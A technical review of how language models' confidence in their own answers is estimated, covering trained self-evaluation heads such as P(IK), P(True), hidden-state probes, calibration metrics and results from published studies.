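# Self-evaluation heads in language models and whether output-layer confidence tracks what a model knows

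## Background: where a confidence estimate can be read, and how it is scored

A self-evaluation head is a small trained component added to a large language model. It takes the vector from the model's last layer and returns the probability that the model's answer is, or will be, correct. Language models tend to write wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones, and a usable probability would let the surrounding system abstain, look something up or pass the question to a larger model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an early version at Anthropic on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Getting the vector requires access to the model's internals, so most of the public evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, up to about 72 billion parameters.

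### From question to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Each token position keeps its own vector, which the model's layers update in turn. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

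Each layer does two things. Its attention step copies information from earlier positions into the current one, and its feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell .$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of a question has access to all of it, which is why most of the estimators discussed below read that token.

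The vector that comes out of the last layer, $h_L$, is the final hidden state. The model rescales it (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, per token. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which turns them into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)).$$

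The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with the probability the model gave it, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do. They also found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. So a signal about correctness that exists halfway up the network could be gone by the last layer, or it could still be in the final hidden state but have little effect on the next word.

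### Three places to read

**Token probabilities.** The estimate that takes the least computation uses numbers the model already produces. It can be the average probability of the answer's tokens, or the entropy at the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible openings. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters and found that first-token entropy alone separates right answers from wrong ones, with a ranking score of about 0.6 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The weakness is that these are probabilities of strings, so "Washington" and "George Washington" compete for the same probability even when both are correct.

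A yes-or-no question gets round that problem. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it is capable of answering a query accurately and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". Write $h$ for the normalised final hidden state and $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ for the two rows of the unembedding. The softmax over two options then reduces to

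$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})\cdot h\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

**A trained head on the final hidden state.** The simplest such head computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, which is nearly the same formula applied to the same vector. The weights come from different sources, since $w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}$ is a by-product of learning to predict text, while $w$ and $b$ are fitted to examples labelled right or wrong. Both kinds can be called output-layer estimators. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate head, a four-layer network that reads the final-layer state of the answer's last token together with the average over all its tokens. It adds about 0.2 milliseconds per answer.

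Confidence can be read from the activations of earlier layers with an intermediate-layer probe, a small classifier that reads the residual stream partway through the model and leaves the model unchanged. In *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) probe the middle layer just before the first answer token. If the probe's confidence exceeds a threshold, the model answers directly. Otherwise, the system searches for documents first.

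Two other common estimates need no access to the network's internals. The first is the confidence the model states as a percentage when asked, and the second is how much several sampled answers agree. Both serve as comparisons for the methods that use the internals.

### Before the answer and after it

An estimate can come before the model has written anything or once the answer is on the page. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as different conditional probabilities. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $c = 1$ if the answer is correct, they are

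$$P(c=1 \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

If a model answers a question correctly in six samples out of ten, the ideal before-answer estimate is 0.6, whatever the model goes on to write. An after-answer estimate can move towards 1 for the six correct answers and towards 0 for the four wrong ones. The training targets should therefore differ. Finlay and colleagues use the share of correct samples for before-answer estimates and the correctness of the particular answer for after-answer estimates. The usual name for this kind of before-answer estimate is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(True) is an after-answer estimate, the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about a particular answer. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) defines confidence for any partial answer, which covers the points in between.

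Estimates made after the answer can use more information, and they usually score better. Ni and colleagues trained a before-answer head and an after-answer head for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The ranking score rose from 0.785 before the answer to 0.884 after it on mathematics, and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. They caution that the two heads also differed in their training targets and in how the hidden states were collected, so the gap can't be attributed to seeing the answer alone. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a gap in the same direction, generally modest and largest in mathematics, when models stated their confidence in words.

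The after-answer estimate is better but slower. In tests by Ni and colleagues, the before-answer estimate was ready within 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the after-answer estimate had to wait one to four minutes for the full solution. The before-answer estimate may therefore be the only useful one for deciding whether to search for documents or whether to attempt the question at all.

### What "knows" can mean

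A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly, under stated conditions, from those it cannot. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Suppose that under one wording, a model gets this right in nine samples out of ten, and its greedy answer is also right. Under a second wording, only two samples in ten are right, and the greedy answer is wrong. Whether the model counts as knowing the fact depends on the conditions chosen.

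*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) would count the fact as known, since its rule requires only one successful wording. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) would place the fact inside the parametric boundary, which includes anything at least one wording can elicit, but outside the outward boundary, which requires success on every wording tested. Chen and colleagues use the greedy answer, so they would place the first query inside the boundary and the second outside. They present this as a heuristic and note that another decoding method might have found a better answer.

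Kadavath and colleagues draw 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and use the share that is correct as the ground truth, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. In the Oasis case, that share is 0.9 for one wording and 0.2 for the other. This is probably the most useful operational definition for training an estimator because it is already a probability. However, a model can score well by guessing. When asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers at random scores about 0.75.

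None of these tests shows whether a fact the model fails to produce is absent from its weights. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate storage from recall. They sample eight answers and count a fact as encoded if the model, given the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, reproduces it in more than half of the gradable ones. They count it as known only if the model meets the same threshold on four separate questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts in the test, but without a reasoning step, frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of them.

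Sok and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They gave the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model they tested. The first token is a hint, so some of these corrections may be guesses. But the models also solved most of the corrected questions without the hint when they sampled their own reasoning, which would be unlikely if they lacked the knowledge.

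An estimator trained on right-or-wrong labels learns to predict whether recall succeeds under one prompt and one decoding rule, because that is what the labels record. It can therefore correctly give an answer a low probability even when the fact is in the weights.

### Ranking and calibration

Three scores recur throughout this literature, and they reward different things.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well an estimate ranks correct cases above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

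Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency, and its best possible value is zero. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better.

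Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly, and two estimators each assign a confidence to every answer. Estimator A gives 0.9 to each correct answer and 0.8 to each incorrect one. Estimator B gives 0.5 to every answer.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Estimator B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

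In all 25 pairings of a correct answer with an incorrect one, A gives the correct answer higher confidence, while B gives both the same confidence. To compute ECE, we group equal forecasts together and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. A's five forecasts of 0.9 have an accuracy of 1, so their gap is 0.1. Its five forecasts of 0.8 have an accuracy of 0, so their gap is 0.8. A's ECE is therefore 0.45. B has a single group with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so its ECE is 0. A's Brier score is $(5 \times 0.1^2 + 5 \times 0.8^2)/10 = 0.325$, and B's is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

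B therefore scores better on two of the three measures, even though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but every answer it rates 0.8 is wrong. With some labelled examples, one can learn to map A's 0.9 to 1 and its 0.8 to 0, which makes A perfect on all three measures. No such mapping can help B, because it gives every question the same number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the confidences match how often the answers are correct.

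The Brier score combines the two properties, and a standard decomposition separates them: Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The decomposition gives 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25 for A and 0 − 0 + 0.25 for B. Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the uncertainty term changes with the model's overall accuracy. For example, if a model nearly always fails on a dataset, a constant low forecast gets a very good score.

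The same pattern appears in real data, in a milder form. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals on 842 questions answered by Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Confidence stated in words had about half the ECE of agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the average accuracy. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

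ECE also depends on how confidence values are binned. In the same comparison, the ECE of a hidden-state probe fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when the number of bins was reduced from 15 to 10. Estimator A's ECE would drop from 0.45 to 0.35 if both of its values landed in one bin. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

The AUROC a confidence estimate needs depends on how it will be used. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. Withholding the least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers. That share was about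 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

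## Training a head to predict whether the model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK) as an estimate based only on the question. Ordinary language-model training does not produce this estimate, so they added a new output to the model and trained it on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They did this with models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

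### From thirty answers to a probability

The labels come from grading the model's own answers. For each question, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1. The prompt also contained ten other trivia questions with their answers, so that the model would reply in a format that could be graded by string comparison. Each of the 30 answers produced a separate training example containing only the question and a label, "IK" (I know) if the answer was correct or "IDK" (I don't know) if it was incorrect.

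The head computes one logit at the last token of the question, and the logistic function turns it into a probability $p$. The training loss is cross-entropy, which adds $-\log p$ for each IK label and $-\log(1-p)$ for each IDK label. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the question contributes

$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{20}{p} + \frac{10}{1-p}.$$

The derivative is zero when $20(1-p) = 10p$, which gives $p = 2/3$. The loss is convex, so this is its only minimum. The average loss per label is 0.637 there, compared with 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.838 at $p = 0.9$. Training on the thirty yes-or-no labels therefore moves the head's prediction towards the same value as training on a single label of 2/3 would.

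The measured share is an estimate of the model's true success rate on a question. If that rate is 2/3, the share among 30 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) explain in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that this noise does not bias the result, because the loss is linear in the label and so its expected value still has its minimum at the true rate. The noise does make training less stable. Kadavath and colleagues found they needed unusually large batches and used 7,680 examples at a time.

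They also fine-tuned the entire model along with the head. This changed the weights in every layer, so the final hidden state that the trained head reads is no longer the one the original model computed. The 30 answers, however, came from the original model. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to compute, at its last layer, how often an earlier version of itself would succeed. Testing whether the original model already had this information in a form that a small head could read would require training a head on a frozen model.

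Kadavath and colleagues also considered using no head and instead training the model to reply with a percentage, in steps of ten, when asked how confident it was that it could answer. They hoped that such a model would adapt to a new subject from a few examples in its prompt, which a newly added head cannot do without training. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they kept the head, which can also be read at any token. They still thought the percentage version was worth another try.

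### How well the head did on other tasks

On held-out trivia questions, the estimates of the 52-billion-parameter model were very well calibrated. To see whether it had learned anything beyond trivia, Kadavath and colleagues tested it on four other tasks:

- **Arithmetic** runs from sums of single digits to products of three-digit numbers.
- **LAMBADA** asks for the missing last word of a story passage.
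- **Python functions** come from GitHub, and a program marks them by running tests.
- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school mathematics problems told as short stories.

They then trained a second version on all four tasks other than GSM8K. The table compares it with the version trained on trivia alone.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia alone | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia alone | Brier, four tasks |
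|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Part of each Brier score comes from a mismatch between training and scoring. The head was trained to predict the share of a question's samples that were correct, but for scoring, a question counted as known if more than half were correct. An ideal estimate of 2/3 for a question with 20 of 30 samples correct therefore has a squared error of 1/9 instead of zero. On GSM8K, the fairly low Brier scores mostly reflect how often the model failed, so AUROC is more informative there.

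A head can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated, as happened with arithmetic. The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the head that had seen arithmetic in training. The good ranking may be partly due to the dataset, because a product of three-digit numbers is obviously harder than 4 plus 9. A head could use that difference without any information about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models.

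LAMBADA was the clearest failure. The trivia head gave nearly all LAMBADA questions a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. On new tasks in general, the head was mostly underconfident. Underconfidence is easy to correct with some labelled examples from the new task when the head ranks questions well, as it did in arithmetic. On LAMBADA its AUROC was only 0.606, so even corrected probabilities would only weakly separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't.

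Training the head on four tasks helped on every task, including GSM8K, which was still not in the training set. On GSM8K, though, the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so one could not have predicted the direction of its calibration error from the earlier result.

Calibration on trivia improved with model size, and so did AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python for heads trained only on trivia. Kadavath and colleagues ran GSM8K only on the largest model because it was too hard for the others, so they could not measure a size trend on the task that most resembles today's reasoning problems.

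### Adding source text and hints

P(IK) can rise when the prompt includes relevant information, which suggests that it reflects more than how obscure a question sounds. Kadavath and colleagues asked the 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though the head had seen no such articles in training.

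The same thing happened across TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles. Adding the article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. This is good evidence that the head responds to the prompt's contents, but weaker evidence that it responds by the right amount, because the experiment did not compare the rise in P(IK) with the rise in the model's accuracy.

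Kadavath and colleagues also tested the heads with hints, adding some or all of a GSM8K problem's written solution to the prompt. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution, and more consistently for the head trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. Wrong hints, taken from the model's own failed solutions, produced lower estimates than correct ones, although the head was still partly misled. Irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, lowered P(IK). The head was therefore better at discounting irrelevant text than at telling a sound solution from a flawed one.

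Li and colleagues built a stricter version of the source-text test, using questions that need three facts in sequence. One question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. Answering it requires one paragraph that identifies the religion (Islam), another that identifies the convert (Ali) and a third that names the arbitrator. The researchers showed the model different subsets of the three and measured how often it answered correctly from each. They filled every prompt to three paragraphs with related but useless ones, so the amount of text stayed the same regardless of how many paragraphs were useful.

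They also asked the model whether it had enough information, with "A" for answering now and "S" for seeking more, and read its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. Before training, this confidence rose with each useful paragraph. On questions of this type, it averaged 0.71 when the model had the first two paragraphs, although the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training on the measured success rates, the confidence for the same prompts was 0.16, and it rose only when the last paragraph was added.

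The same difference appears in a medical case. A two-day-old boy is vomiting and has not passed stool, and the diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy confirms. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B was right in two of ten samples. Its untrained confidence was 0.96 and its trained confidence was 0.50, which is closer but still far too high. Adding an X-ray raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.4, but the trained confidence barely changed, at 0.51. When the biopsy was added as well, the success rate rose to 1.0 and the trained confidence to 0.97.

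These results bear on the rodeo example, where the estimate jumped from 18% to 78%. The model appears to have recognized that the answer is on the page, but an estimator could make a similar jump just because the page is about rodeo halls of fame. Kadavath and colleagues' finding about irrelevant hints is evidence against the crudest version of this worry, but those hints came from unrelated problems, so the finding does not cover text on the right topic that lacks the answer.

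Li and colleagues also measured what training on varied evidence adds. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B only on prompts with complete evidence and another on all subsets, for the same number of steps. They correlated changes in confidence with changes in success rate between prompts for the same question. On the three-fact questions, the correlation was 0.36 before training, 0.53 after training on complete evidence and 0.67 after training on all subsets. Some sensitivity to evidence therefore appears without training on varied evidence, as Kadavath and colleagues found, but such training increases it.

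### When guessing looks like knowledge

The composite-number example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans in a footnote, shows a flaw in the training label. There are 74 composite numbers between 1 and 100, so a model that picks at random will be right in about 22 of 30 samples. Its label will be close to 0.74, about the same as for a trivia fact that the model recalls in three attempts out of four. Training on these labels therefore doesn't teach a head to distinguish the two cases.

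More samples do not help, since they only measure the 0.74 more precisely. Checking how much the answers vary does not help either, because a guesser would name many different numbers, but so might a model that knows what a composite number is. Kadavath and colleagues found that on programming problems, larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked, and the variety of answers became a worse predictor of success as the models grew. They had expected varied answers to be a sign of ignorance.

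How much this matters depends on the use. For deciding whether to attempt a question, 0.74 is the right number, because a lucky answer is as correct as any other. Li and colleagues take this view and define evidence as sufficient to the extent that the model succeeds with it. As a measure of what the model knows, the label can be badly wrong, and the error grows when there are fewer plausible answers. One of their medical datasets offers four diagnoses, so blind guessing gives a success rate of about 0.25. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiple-choice questions for this reason. It uses open-ended questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, which leave much less room for luck, although guessing "United States" will still be correct for some medal questions.

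### Before-answer predictors on current models

Newer open models also contain a usable signal of whether they know the answer before they give it. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports this signal on two open-ended question sets and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The biggest change since 2022 is that most researchers now leave the model frozen. This lets them test whether the signal exists without fine-tuning, a question Kadavath and colleagues left open because they fine-tuned their model.

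Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use about the simplest predictor possible. They record the activations at the last token of each question in one intermediate layer, and average them separately for the questions the model goes on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the two averages is a direction $w$, and the score of a new question with activation $h$ is its projection onto that direction:

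$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the averages. On TriviaQA, this gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. That is below Kadavath and colleagues' 0.864, but the models and labels differ too, so one can't tell how much of the gap comes from fine-tuning. The method needs little data. Performance was already robust with 160 examples, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500.

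The before-answer head in Ni and colleagues' later *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reads the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The confidence loss did not change the weights of their model, Qwen3-8B, which was being trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The head's AUROC of 0.785 on mathematics therefore shows that a useful part of the signal reaches the final hidden state without any training to put it there.

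#### Cheaper labels

Drawing thirty samples per question takes a lot of compute, and most later work uses fewer. Ni and colleagues average over eight answers already generated during reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues draw ten. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) draws 20 and measures what the model knows by the share that are correct, keeping the old name P(IK). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a single greedy answer, so a question the model gets right 60% of the time is labeled only yes or no.

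Kale has a different way to get a graded label from one answer per question. A first probe is trained to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. A second predictor is then trained to reproduce the first probe's probability $t_i$ for each question $i$ from the hidden state before the answer, by minimising $\sum_i(\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$. The second predictor recovered much of the first probe's calibration advantage and carried over to other datasets in the same domain.

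#### Percentages and letters

The confidence that models state in words before answering, without being trained to do so, is still a weak signal of whether they know the answer. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage before they answered. The percentages had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared stated percentages with their direction on six models and six datasets, and the direction ranked questions better in 33 of 36 cases. Neither result shows whether Kadavath and colleagues were right to drop their percentage version, because in that version they would have trained the model to state the number.

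Li and colleagues use a method between asking the model for a percentage and adding a head. The model replies with the letter "A" or "S", which are already in its vocabulary, so it needs no new output. The estimate is the probability of a token rather than a number the model writes. This avoids an ambiguity in stated percentages, since if a model writes "80%", one could trust either that figure or the probability the model gave to writing it. Li and colleagues train a small set of extra weights on a copy of the model, so the model is again not frozen.

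The method worked on three Qwen models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and on the much larger Kimi K2.6. Training on at most 200 problems per dataset raised AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.77–0.86. But much of the improvement in Brier score came from correcting the scale of the confidence. For Kimi K2.6 on the three-fact questions, rescaling the untrained confidence alone reduced the score from 0.184 to 0.142, and the full training reduced it further to 0.134.

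#### New subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained direction transferred to simple arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, but barely to GSM8K, where AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.60, close to chance. Kadavath and colleagues found the same contrast in 2022, with 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions did not improve the GSM8K results, so a shortage of training data does not explain them.

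Probabilities still transfer less well than rankings. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on free-text diagnosis questions and tested it on the four-option set. Training raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.746 but worsened the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167, so the model's estimates became less accurate as probabilities. When they trained on the four-option set and tested on free-text questions, both scores improved. Ni and colleagues' head, trained on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.124 on mathematics and 0.268 on factual questions.

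#### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a predictor given only the question has to anticipate the result of that reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. The probes predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. Their average AUROC on three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, even though the model solved more problems at high effort.

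The average exaggerates how much AUROC falls at high reasoning effort. One of its three sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model missed just two of them at high effort. AUROC on that set fell from 0.731 to 0.375, which accounts for about four fifths of the drop in the average. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, it stayed at about 0.85. The decline was real on GSM8K, from 0.767 to 0.680, and on a set of nearly 3,000 school-competition problems, from 0.793 to 0.691. A non-linear probe appeared to recover most of the loss, averaging 0.76 at high effort, but that recovery also comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Longer reasoning probably makes success harder to predict from the question, though not on every kind of problem.

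Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the estimates to route problems between models. They trained a probe for each of five model settings and sent each problem to the setting with the highest value of $\hat{p} - \lambda\hat{c}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat{c}$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ the weight on cost. On MATH, this roughly matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. The saving was much smaller compared with the cheaper option of running every problem at medium effort, which gave 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, while one configuration of the router gave 91.7% for $10.35.

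## Judging an answer the model has already written

One can ask a model whether an answer it has written is true. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer at temperature 1, then placed it below the question in a second prompt and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A), divided by the total for both options. It requires no training, only the extra computation of processing the second prompt.

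### P(True) as a linear reading

P(True) has the same form as the yes-or-no estimate P(Yes). Let $h$ be the normalised final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and let $w_T$ and $w_F$ be the unembedding rows for the two labels, each assumed to be a single token. Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in their ratio and leaves the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)} = (w_T - w_F)\cdot h = d\cdot h.$$

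P(True) is the logistic function of this number. The vocabulary fixes $d$, whereas a linear head, $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, learns its own direction $w$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$ has no effect on P(True), but a trained head can use any information about correctness it contains.

The direction $d$ has no built-in connection with truth. In Kadavath and colleagues' prompt, it is the difference between the rows for two letters, and only the prompt makes "A" mean "True". The layers below have to evaluate the answer and write the result along $d$. P(True) is therefore linear only in its last step, and how well it works depends on how well those layers do this.

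The formula also explains how P(True) can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Sok and colleagues split the final hidden state into its average over many questions, $\bar h$, and each question's deviation from that average, $\delta$. Applied to P(True), this gives

$$d\cdot h = d\cdot\bar h + d\cdot\delta.$$

The first term is the same for every question asked with a given prompt. Suppose it equals 2, and the second term is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. The log-odds are then 3 and 1, so P(True) is 0.95 for correct answers and 0.73 for incorrect ones. Every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, but the model still rates the incorrect ones as probably true. A trained head can remove the constant through $b$, which would change the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

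A verdict can be spelled in several ways. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reads the answer to a similar prompt from five forms of each word, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space. Summing the probabilities of several forms makes the log-odds a difference between two logarithms of sums, which is no longer exactly linear in $h$. Letter labels mostly avoid this problem.

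Training a linear probe on the same vector can test whether the fixed direction misses something. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this comparison on models at different stages of pretraining to separate what a final hidden state encodes from what the model's unembedding expresses. If a trained head predicts correctness better than P(True) from the same $h$, that would be evidence that $h$ encodes information about correctness that the unembedding does not express.

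### Results without training

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the true-or-false format on answers written by people, pairing the correct option from a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model had more trouble judging its own answers. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

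A likely reason is that a model rates its own mistakes as plausible. When the researchers had models of different sizes judge each other's answers, the smaller models' answers were easier for judges of every size to classify.

Twenty worked examples from the same task improved calibration much more than AUROC, as expected if the examples mainly corrected the constant term or the scale. Some results labelled "zero-shot" also used a fixed prompt with six worked examples, though none from the test set. With that prompt, the largest model noticeably separated correct from incorrect answers, but it gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 0.5.

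Changing the temperature would not have solved the arithmetic problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing the logits of a model trained further on human feedback by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three multiple-choice tests. With two options, this changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. But it never moves a value across 0.5, so correcting a general bias towards "True" also requires an offset.

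They improved the results further by showing the model other answers it had sampled. In one example, the question was who was the third president of the United States, and the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. They then asked the model whether James Monroe was correct. Showing five samples improved performance significantly on short-answer tasks, but helped less with programs and GSM8K solutions. Some of the gain may come from seeing which answers agree, which one could also measure by counting matching answers. The method also requires generating five answers instead of one.

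Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. However, size alone does not make P(True) reliable. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested it on OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found AUROCs close to chance on three question sets (0.51, 0.46 and 0.54).

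*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) also reports a result near 0.50 for P(True). A trained version of P(IK) did no better there, although other researchers have got useful rankings from such heads. The implementation may therefore partly explain these results, but P(True) can't be assumed to work on a new model without a test.

### Retraining the model with adapters

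Training can change every weight in the model, as it did for P(IK), but then anyone who wants the original model's answers must keep a second copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the product $BA$ restores the original model.

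Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three ways to learn from graded answers:

- **Probe** trains a small neural network on the last-layer features of a frozen model that has read the question and the proposed answer.
- **LoRA** trains the same kind of network together with adapters, so the features can change too.
- **LoRA + Prompt** asks the model whether the answer is correct and trains the adapters to make it reply "ii" for yes or "i" for no.

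The last method is a trained form of P(True), since the estimate still comes from two tokens in the vocabulary. LoRA adapters usually leave the unembedding unchanged, in which case training changes the hidden state to suit the existing direction rather than finding a better direction for the original hidden state.

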